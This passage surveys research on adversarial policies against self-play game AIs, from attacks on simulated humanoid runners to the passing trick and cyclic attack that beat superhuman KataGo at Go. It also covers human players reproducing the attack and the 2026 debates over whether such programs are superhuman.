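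Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. These adversaries won by physical contact, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. The defence could be seen as a failure, because it stopped one attack but left the victim just as easy to beat. But it may also have removed the stranger weakness, since the next adversary had to use something closer to ordinary blocking. The researchers took this possibility as a reason to expect that more rounds of retraining, or a large and varied pool of opponents, would work better, though one round could not settle the question.

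Later work reported more success. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trained stronger adversaries by having them learn to imitate their opponent, and its authors found that retraining victims against them gave *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) "substantially more resilient" agents when other attack algorithms were used. The runners of Gleave and colleagues had also seemed safe after retraining, until someone trained a fresh adversary against them. (The method has since spread beyond contests. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, adapted it to cooperative games, where an adversary could otherwise succeed just by refusing to help its partner.)

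### Perhaps only weak agents break

These results did not necessarily mean that strong Go programs were vulnerable. Wang and colleagues describe the robot victims as subhuman and note that in such simulations an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A humanoid that slightly misplaces a foot can fall and lose. A Go program chooses among discrete moves, so a small change in its network's output usually doesn't change its choice. It can also search ahead and reject a bad move before playing it.

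The overfitting that Bansal and colleagues reported strengthens the objection, because their agents already had trouble with unfamiliar opponents that were not trying to exploit them. Gleave and colleagues replied that their victims could beat a range of opponents, so they were not merely tuned to a single partner. That answers the charge that the victims had learned nothing general, but they may still have been too weak to represent self-play agents at their best, and finding out required attacking a strong agent.

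### A best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues did this with a replica of AlphaZero. They started from local best response, a technique from computer poker that looks a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. The formula has to suit the game, and the results depend heavily on its setup. Timbers and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network that learns from games against the frozen victim, and they replaced the short lookahead with Monte Carlo tree search.

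At its own turns, the attacker's search explores moves as AlphaZero's does, but at the victim's turns it uses the victim's policy to choose the reply. Suppose a trap loses if the victim finds the one correct answer and wins otherwise, and this victim finds that answer 10% of the time. An ordinary search assumes good play by both sides, so once it has found the answer, it values the trap at close to −1. The attacker's search values the trap at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it chooses a line that no sound player would.

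Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on opponents with known weaknesses. Against a player that moves at random, it earned at least 90% of the best possible score in every game tested, and 100% in Go. Against very simple poker players, such as one that always calls, it earned between 77% and 100%, so it can miss part of what there is to exploit. It also needed far more computing power than the attack on the robots. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialized processors just to generate games.

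Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of Go games against the AlphaZero replica when the replica used no search, and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. These are average payoffs of 0.8 and 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

### Two pointless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes so plain that even a beginner could recognize them. They borrowed the idea of adversarial examples from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Every change to a Go board is visible, so they instead took positions from real games, added one or two stones where they would make no difference to the game, and checked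 whether the program still played sensibly.

In one of their examples, Black can kill a large group of white stones, and KataGo finds the move. After the researchers add a useless stone of each colour far away, KataGo with 50 simulations saves four of its own stones and gives up the much bigger capture, a mistake that even an amateur can see. The search misses the killing move because the network now gives it too low a probability for 50 simulations to explore it properly.

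To find such positions automatically, Lan and colleagues needed a judge. They used KataGo with 800 simulations, which they called the examiner. An added stone had to lie in territory that already clearly belonged to one side, and it could change the examiner's estimated chance of winning by at most 0.1 compared with a pass. They then looked for two kinds of error:

- In a value attack, the program's estimate of its winning chances is about right in the original position and wrong by at least 0.5 after the change.
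- In a policy attack, the program's preferred move is good in the original position, but after the change it prefers a move that lowers its winning chances by at least 0.5.

The examiner could have the same blind spot as the program under attack, since both used KataGo. So the researchers made the examiner also consider, in the changed position, the move it had judged best in the original position.

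A typical game offered about 600,000 changed positions, far too many for the examiner to judge. The researchers found a way to discard most of them. Let $V$ be the examiner's estimate and $v$ the program's, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the positions before and after the change. A successful value attack needs $|v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$, and a harmless change needs $|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$. Together, these give

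$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

The left-hand side needs no evaluation from the examiner beyond the one already made of the original position. This quick test ruled out more than 99% of the candidates, and the whole method was usually more than 100 times faster than checking every candidate.

Without search, all four programs tested were easy to fool. Policy attacks, which try to lure a program into a bad move by adding up to two stones, succeeded in 92% of games against the network of KataGo, the strongest player, and in 96–97% against those of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Leela Zero resisted value attacks better than KataGo did, even though KataGo beats it in over 99% of games when both use 800 simulations.

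The next table shows how search affected the policy attack on KataGo.

| Simulations per move | Success with one added stone | Success with up to two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A little search did not help KataGo and sometimes made it more vulnerable, but at 50 simulations the attack became noticeably harder. Even then, the value attack with up to two stones succeeded in 58% of games. The percentages are based on only 19 games, so 58% means 11 of them. KataGo handled most of the changed positions correctly, and finding its rare errors took systematically testing many positions. An attack counted as successful if it found a single error anywhere in a game, and at 50 simulations KataGo had to evaluate about 90,000 positions per game on average during the policy attack.

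Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were pointless. They recognized all of the program's bad moves as losing when it had played without search, but could confirm only 70% when it had searched, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

Many of the policy attacks worked because the programs rely heavily on the most recent moves. KataGo's network takes these moves as input, and in normal play the last one often indicates which part of the board matters most. Adding a useless stone in a corner hides that clue. In the example with the large capture, the network found the killing move without any search once its input showed White's last real move as the latest one. As a simple remedy, Lan and colleagues averaged the network's recommendations over two versions of the move history, one of them with earlier moves placed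 last. For the network without search, this lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

Wang and colleagues object that the input is unrealistic for much the same reason. The two extra stones enter the move history as if each player had placed one just before KataGo's turn, which means that KataGo wasted its previous move. Adding a single stone has the same problem. The player who didn't place it has to pass to keep the turn order, so KataGo has either wasted a stone or passed for no reason. A strong program would almost never do either, so KataGo's self-play games contain hardly any such histories. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves also wouldn't need the extra stones, and could simply make it resign or play the worst move on the board.

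Lan and colleagues applied a different standard. They think a program with a general understanding of Go should be able to play reasonably from any legal position, as a person can, whatever strange moves led to it. KataGo at low search failed by that standard. But the failure matters in a real game only if an opponent can bring it about, and they acknowledged having no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they had found. They suggested training an agent against one particular program to do this. Wang and colleagues were already working on such an agent for KataGo, but Lan and colleagues were not impressed by its first version. It won only because computer scoring counted dead stones that nobody had captured, and by human judgement it had lost.

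## 2022: how KataGo was beaten at superhuman settings

Wang and colleagues soon had a better attack than the one Lan and colleagues had dismissed. They patched KataGo against the scoring trick, then used the same method to train a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary wins by capturing a huge group of stones, so its victories don't depend on how dead stones are counted. The attack works even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human.

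### Training against a frozen KataGo

The adversary is an AlphaZero-style program with its own policy head, value head and tree search. Wang and colleagues trained it with a modified version of KataGo's code, replacing self-play with what they call victim-play. In every training game, the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo, and its network learns only from the adversary's own turns. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught the network to imitate KataGo.

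The tree search also had to change, because KataGo doesn't play like the adversary. The search uses the adversary's network on the adversary's turns, much as in the attack by Timbers and colleagues on AlphaZero. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy head.

This sampling variant models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, the model underestimates it, because search may avoid mistakes that the raw policy would make. A recursive variant corrects this by running a separate KataGo search every time KataGo is to move in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget, so with 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, choosing one move could take about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one to test how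 much a more accurate model would help.

The adversary's network started from random weights, because gray-box access doesn't allow an attacker to copy KataGo's. A random start also makes training more likely to find strange strategies instead of producing a slightly better KataGo. A random network loses almost every game, but it can still learn from those losses because it also trains on KataGo's extra prediction tasks, such as predicting who will own each point at the end. The adversary's network is also small, and evaluates a position with about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's strongest network needs.

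Wang and colleagues trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from its entire training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on to the next once it won more than half of its games. After it had beaten the strongest network playing without search, the researchers gradually increased that network's visits. This prevents disengagement, because the adversary always faces an opponent it has some chance of beating.

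### Winning with a pass

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. Its curriculum covered six networks, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the strongest one at the time. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network. Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training computation.

The adversary takes one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then places some weak stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game with the weak stones still on the board.

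An invented example shows how this changes the score. Black, the adversary, holds a corner worth 90 points and has ten hopeless stones elsewhere. White has 70 stones outside the corner, and the remaining 191 points form one connected empty region. Two human players would remove the ten stones, giving White 271 points. Under the rules of the experiment, the stones stay because White's loose surrounding groups are not pass-alive. The empty region borders both colours, so its points count for neither player. Black wins by 100 points to White's 76.5, which includes a komi of 6.5.

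KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions if it trains on enough of them.

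A much cruder opponent could exploit the same weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves around the edge of the board and passes whenever that would win. As White, it won 45% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, mostly because of komi. The network from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a program that played random moves anywhere on the board.

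A little search protects KataGo from this attack. When a simulation follows KataGo's pass with a second pass, the simulated game ends, and the search uses the actual result instead of the value head's mistaken estimate. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of its games to the adversary's sampling search and 88% to its recursive search. With 16 visits, it lost 8% to the recursive search, and with 32 or more the attack no longer worked.

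These results are much weaker than the team's original claim. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported that its adversary won more than half of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman. The team later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of normal matches.

### The dispute over the scoring rule

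Many Go players thought the attack proved little. In *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, commenters objected that KataGo would have won the published games under any rules that people use. One argued that KataGo had behaved exactly as people would want, because its developers had built it for human users, who would find it annoying if it always captured every dead stone.

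Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the experiment and would not have won under any area-scoring rules it has ever supported. Its optional settings for friendlier play against humans were also switched off. He added that the network had failed at something it was trained to do, because it learns to imitate the results of KataGo's own search, which can detect that the pass loses.

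Another commenter accepted most of this but didn't think it was a problem for KataGo. Large areas full of dead, uncaptured stones may be so rare in self-play that the network hardly had a chance to learn about them. Teaching it to recognize them would use up capacity it needs for ordinary positions, when a small amount of search already catches the mistake.

These rules were the most common setting in KataGo's training, but David Wu estimated that they made up only a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10–20% counting rule sets that differ in ways irrelevant to the attack. Still, even 2% of KataGo's roughly 57 million training games is more than a million games. The mistake was therefore real under the rules KataGo was playing by, but it is weak evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight, and few people use the program with so little search.

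Gleave, McLean and colleagues also defend the attack in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). They consider it largely luck that the flaw doesn't matter under human rules, because KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play Go. They suspect the flaw lasted for years because no human player could win by exploiting it.

### The patch

Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack with a hand-written rule. The patched KataGo may pass only if it has no legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, so it has to play on until its territory is secure enough for Tromp-Taylor scoring. A second rule stops it from playing inside that territory, where it could fill its own liberties and lose the stones.

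The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games against the patched program. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength in normal games. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits it won 461.

The patch also introduced a new weakness. In a seki, where filling a shared liberty loses stones, the right move is often to pass. The patched KataGo isn't allowed to pass, so it has to fill the liberty and lose the stones. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It regularly set up such positions against the patched KataGo but lost to the original. Since a win against the patched version could therefore be due to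 the patch, they also tested their main adversary against the original.

### Finding the cyclic attack

That adversary started from random weights and trained against the patched KataGo. For a while the run seemed to be failing. A team member recalled in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that they had considered cancelling it but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate suddenly rose.

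Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert amateur player, examined games from different stages of training to see how the strategy had developed. At first, the adversary won by capturing groups whose liberties KataGo had misjudged, but he found no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, and surrounding that group with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo overlooked the danger to the whole group and sometimes filled one of the group's last two liberties itself. This strategy worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

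From about 270 million steps on, the adversary mostly used the cyclic attack, in which it got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then captured it. It struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, because KataGo could usually detect the capture in advance. Towards the end of training, it learned to set traps that KataGo would have had to detect several moves earlier to escape. The final version had trained for 545 million steps.

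As the adversary got better at beating strong networks, it got worse at beating a very weak one from early in KataGo's training. Pelrine doubted that the weak network was any better at detecting the danger. Like many human beginners, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save the group. The strong networks rightly skip such moves in normal games, which leaves them more exposed to this attack.

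### One game, move by move

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes Pelrine's analysis of a typical game. In that game, the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary, trained for 498 million steps, plays White with 600.

White plays poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its winning chances at over 90%. Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage in Black's position. At move 20, White begins to build a small group in the top left that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White stays close to the edges, which gives Black control of the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this makes KataGo more likely to ignore White's later moves in the centre, because Black already looks so strong there.

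Black's stones gradually close around the small White group and join into a ring. At move 74, White starts to use the supposedly dead stones as part of a second encirclement, around the outside of Black's ring. Building this outer encirclement takes more than 100 moves.

The ring's liberties lie along its inner and outer edges. If Black captured the White stones inside the ring or broke through the White stones surrounding it, the ring could make eyes or connect to other Black groups. While both sets of White stones survive, White can fill the liberties one by one and capture the ring, because it doesn't have two eyes.

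Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, White closes the trap at move 189, and Black can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern throughout the adversary's games. The adversary builds rings and wins only on boards of 12 × 12 points or more. Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves. These groups are very rare in normal games, but the adversary can produce one in almost every game. Later researchers looked inside the network for the cause of this weakness.

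### Confident until the last moment

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. This estimate often changes only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more gradually.

In some games, KataGo's estimate first swings back and forth. The table shows one such game, in which the original, unpatched KataGo played White with 4,096 visits.

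| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |
| 273 | The adversary captures the ring |

During these moves, the players were fighting over a ko, a position in which each side can keep retaking a single stone. KataGo's search looked far enough ahead to reach the capture only some of the time. Its estimate jumped from below 1% to above 99% within a few moves, which suggests that it had no stable judgement of whether the ring was alive. KataGo lost this game by 140.5 points.

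### Win rates and cost

The next table gives the final adversary's results against KataGo's strongest network. The adversary always used 600 visits. When KataGo used one visit, it did not search.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
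| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did at least as well against the original KataGo as against the patched one, so it was not relying on a side effect of the patch. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits is an average payoff of about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore close to the maximum of 1.

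The last two results are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. The 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at a million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million, so chance could explain the difference. In the test at ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time. A program that searches this way is somewhat weaker than one that uses the same number of visits on a single thread. But the adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 visits.

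KataGo's strength in these tests is an estimate. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and used results between programs to compare it with KataGo. They estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, and is more than 600 Elo points above the best human at 512 visits. A 600-point gap corresponds to winning about 97% of games. The calculation assumes that strength is transitive at this level, which the adversary's wins show is not always true. But the estimated lead at 4,096 visits is so large that KataGo would still be superhuman if the estimate were moderately wrong.

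Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. It played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but each game late in the curriculum took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much. An earlier stage of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

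The cyclic attack therefore took about 100 times as much compute to find as the passing trick. If we judge exploitability by the effort needed to find a winning line, as Timbers and colleagues suggest, KataGo is much more robust to the cyclic attack than to the passing trick. But the attack only has to be found once. The finished adversary needs only 600 visits per move with a small network, and people soon learned to use the attack without a computer.

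### What more search can and can't do

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every possible continuation and never make a mistake. To test how much a realistic amount of search helps, Pelrine selected ten games that the patched KataGo had lost to an older version of the adversary. In each game, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it preferred a winning move.

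| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the game) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The first row is zero by design, because the team chose positions that KataGo had misplayed. The other rows show that more search improved its judgement. A lower win rate for the adversary would not be enough to prove this, because KataGo might instead build fewer rings when it searches more, or become harder for the adversary to predict.

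But an adversary that trains against more search learns to make its trap harder to detect. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits.

Two extra moves can make a trap much harder to find. KataGo's value head rates the ring as safe, so the search does not detect the danger until it reaches a position very close to the capture. In a hypothetical case where the search has to consider five plausible moves at each turn, looking two moves further takes about 25 times as many visits.

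The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to choose a single move in each. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about 100 times what programs normally use in tournaments, and even ten million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search therefore makes KataGo less vulnerable, but no practical amount removes the vulnerability.

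The adversary's own mistakes also partly explain its lower win rates at high search. It chooses its moves as if KataGo did not search at all. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had reached a winning position before letting the ring escape. When the team reran these five positions with the recursive search, the adversary found the right move in all of them once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. Two positions took only 10 simulated visits, and the hardest took 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

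The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. More than that did not help and may have made it slightly worse. Its strength seems to come from having learned what this particular KataGo will do rather than from looking far ahead.

### The novice who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, a Go novice, played the adversaries himself to check that they had not simply become better at Go than KataGo. According to *Human games* on the project's website, he beat the final cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times.

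The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo would easily beat Wang, and Wang beats the adversary. This is the same loop as in the earlier example with the champion, the amateur and the trick player. The adversary's win rate against KataGo is therefore almost useless for predicting how it would do against anyone else.

Two games against one person are weak evidence, but the team also ran the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

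The adversary might have played better against people if its search had used an accurate model of them instead of predicting their moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have made much difference, since the adversary also did poorly against some older KataGo networks. Even if it had, the case for non-transitivity would not be much weaker, because a generally strong Go player doesn't need a model of a novice to win.

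In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player describes how this weakness shows in the adversary's winning games. After reaching a won position, the adversary often makes several moves that would let KataGo escape. KataGo doesn't detect the danger and misses these chances, so the adversary never learns that the moves were mistakes.

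## 2023–2026: people repeat the attack, and dispute what it shows

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, so it might have been exploiting a weakness specific to KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Why a 3.5% win rate counts

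The team counts even a 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo as evidence of a flaw, because the adversary should hardly ever have won. Tony Wang explained the argument in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong forum post from early 2023. On one list of professional ratings, the world's top player stood at 3,828. A player who beat them in 3.5% of games would be rated about 3,245, which is still among the best 250 in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% of games against it should take at least a top professional, but the adversary loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur.

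Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win about one game in 100,000, and the gap between a novice and ELF OpenGo is probably larger than that. The adversary won about one game in 29. According to Wang, it won these games with the cyclic attack, so the wins were not just the result of random blunders by its opponents.

The adversary was also handicapped because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often played moves it had not predicted. David Wu tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand and found that all three misjudged ring-shaped groups as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the low win rates mostly reflect the adversary's training against a different program, though differences in style may also make some programs less likely to build a ring.

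Wang also pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese programs, misjudge such positions. He warned that this doesn't prove an opponent could reach those positions in a real game. Human players soon did so against FineArt, according to Wang and colleagues, who report that people have also used the cyclic attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and another program, Sai.

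### Pelrine plays the attack himself

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He played on the KGS server without computer help and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, nearly 800 times what the team thinks KataGo needs to be superhuman.

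Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. The Bilibili user who posted the video also seems to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

Pelrine is a strong amateur. According to the LessWrong post, he probably reached 6 dan amateur, which is comparable to an international master in chess, and the post's readers probably could not beat KataGo themselves. The attacker has to encircle the program's stones without letting them break out, and recognize which threats need an answer. So the attack takes some skill at Go, but far less than beating KataGo in a normal game would.

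Pelrine's wins reveal more about the weakness than the adversary's do. The adversary could query KataGo's network, so it could have learned how that particular network responds in thousands of positions, whereas a person can only remember a general plan. Pelrine had also seen relatively few games, and he had no access to the weights or move probabilities of the programs he played. Wang and colleagues conclude that somebody could develop an attack on an open-source system and use it against a closed one.

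Pelrine's results also put a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, using only a human player's games. If he could keep up a 90% win rate, the bot's exploitability was at least 0.8.

### Shin Jin-seo needs two stones

In normal play, even the world's best player is weaker than KataGo. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against it in Seoul to mark the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. Lee had played without a handicap, but Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 18.5 points, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026), he said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible.

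羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the first game, says that Shin had five hours plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Korea JoongAng Daily writes that KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If "variations" means visits, this is about 200 times as much search as Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman.

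| Game | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves | An unfamiliar early move by KataGo unsettled Shin, and he lost his lead through a mistake in the middle of the game |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves | A known opening sequence of 53 moves settled about a quarter of the board, and Shin later cut a large White group in two |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves | Shin avoided complicated fights and built territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95% |

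The match reports describe opening theory, a fight in the centre and careful territorial play, but nothing like a cyclic attack. Shin did prepare for KataGo specifically, and in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he explains that he planned to play defensively and exploit the fact that it plays only the move it rates best. He told The Korea Times that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when behind. Self-play may explain this caution, because a gamble that works only if the opponent makes a mistake seldom pays off against an equally strong copy. Shin's preparation helped him keep a lead he had been given, whereas the cyclic attack wins from far behind.

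Three games are too few to establish how large a handicap Shin needs. He had never won with two stones in practice, even against a weaker KataGo with less time per move, and after the match he said he still wasn't confident he could beat it consistently. Some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones. In NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* (2026), Shin says playing with two stones but giving back two or three points would be very hard, though not impossible.

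Pelrine gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap, while Shin received a two-stone handicap from it. This difference comes from the strategy each of them used. If it reflected general strength, Pelrine, an amateur, would be eleven stones stronger than Shin, the world's best player. The two men faced different versions of the program, and KataGo's training has included some positions from the cyclic attack since December 2022. But KataGo was already far stronger than any human in normal play when Pelrine beat it, so its later progress cannot explain the difference.

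### Ke Jie's claim

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs. He said they win by finding a bug rather than by real strength. According to Ke, they pretend to be hopeless at Go, and the program doesn't detect the trick and always ends up losing its stones. The fullest account of his remarks is *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026), which a user uploaded to the Chinese portal NetEase (网易).

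Ke mentions two players who can do this. He says the brother of the Japanese professional Shibano Toramaru can now give a program nine stones. The NetEase post describes the brother as a professional and a programmer who has repeatedly beaten older versions of FineArt and KataGo. Ke also says that the other player, Jiang Weijie, once showed him a crushing win against a top-level program.

凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), also uploaded by a user, adds that Ke was certain he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. In the NetEase version, he starts a sentence about this but does not finish it. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

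Much of what Ke says is plausible because Pelrine had already won while giving nine stones more than three years earlier. Ke's description also fits the cyclic attack, although neither post mentions a ring-shaped group. But Ke's word is the only evidence that the method still works against the strongest programs of 2026. Neither post includes a game record or states which version of a program lost, how much it searched or how many games it played. Ke describes what others have done and does not mention winning a game this way himself.

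Shin's match is a small reason for doubt. He earned a bonus of 50 million won for each win and had spent months studying KataGo. According to NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* (2026), he found it painful to give up his own style for a defensive one. He had good reason to use a reliable trick against that version of KataGo if he knew one. But he may not have known how to carry out the attack, or may have thought it out of place in an anniversary match.

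### Is KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post argues that the best Go programs are not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat them. Its writer originally called Go "unsolved" in the title, but agreed to change it after commenters pointed out that a game is solved when perfect play is known.

One commenter still considered the argument misleading because, in his view, people were only carrying out a strategy that a machine had found in a long and expensive training run. He compared this to having a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If someone queried the simulator millions of times, trained a program to find a weakness and then exploited that weakness against the real Carlsen, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten him. The history of the attack gives this objection some support. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs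 have played against it and studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their own search found them.

The post's writer replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If a computer found the refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings and a player used it to beat him, people would say the player had won, not the computer. The same would be true if the idea came from a friend or a book. Nobody can memorize every line of play, so the computer has to provide an idea short enough to remember and general enough to use in new positions. Players call this teaching strategy when a human coach does it.

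The writer accepts that winning a game against Carlsen would not count as beating him if two silly opening moves made him have a stroke and play at random. The cyclic attack seems closer to a strategy than to such a trick, because it can take more than 100 moves to set up and the attacker has to adapt it to each game.

The comparison with Carlsen is weaker in other respects. Another commenter expected Carlsen to already have an answer to any refutation of an opening he kept playing, but a downloaded copy of KataGo makes the same mistake in the next game. The writer also doubts that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit, and KataGo's losses are so strange because it does have one.

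The preparation argument seems right about who won Pelrine's games. But whether KataGo is superhuman depends on what the word means. If it means stronger than every human in normal play, KataGo qualifies, and Shin's need for a handicap supports this. Wang and colleagues use the word in this sense and treat robustness separately. If it means that no human can regularly beat the program, the version Pelrine played does not qualify. Under this second definition, a program can stop being superhuman without changing, because people have learned how to beat it.

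### Did the programs learn what a living group is?

The LessWrong post's writer was more surprised by what the attack suggested about KataGo's concepts. Liberties, living groups and dead groups are fundamental to Go, and human players improve in large part by getting better at recognizing them. The writer had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned these concepts reliably. KataGo seems instead to have learned something that works in almost every normal position but can fail badly when an opponent builds the right kind of exception.

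The writer counted this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to learn the same concepts because those concepts reflect the world's structure. A commenter agreed that it was serious evidence. Few concepts are as clear as a liberty in Go, so if a program can train on millions of games and still learn only a close imitation of that concept, the same could easily happen with less precise ones.

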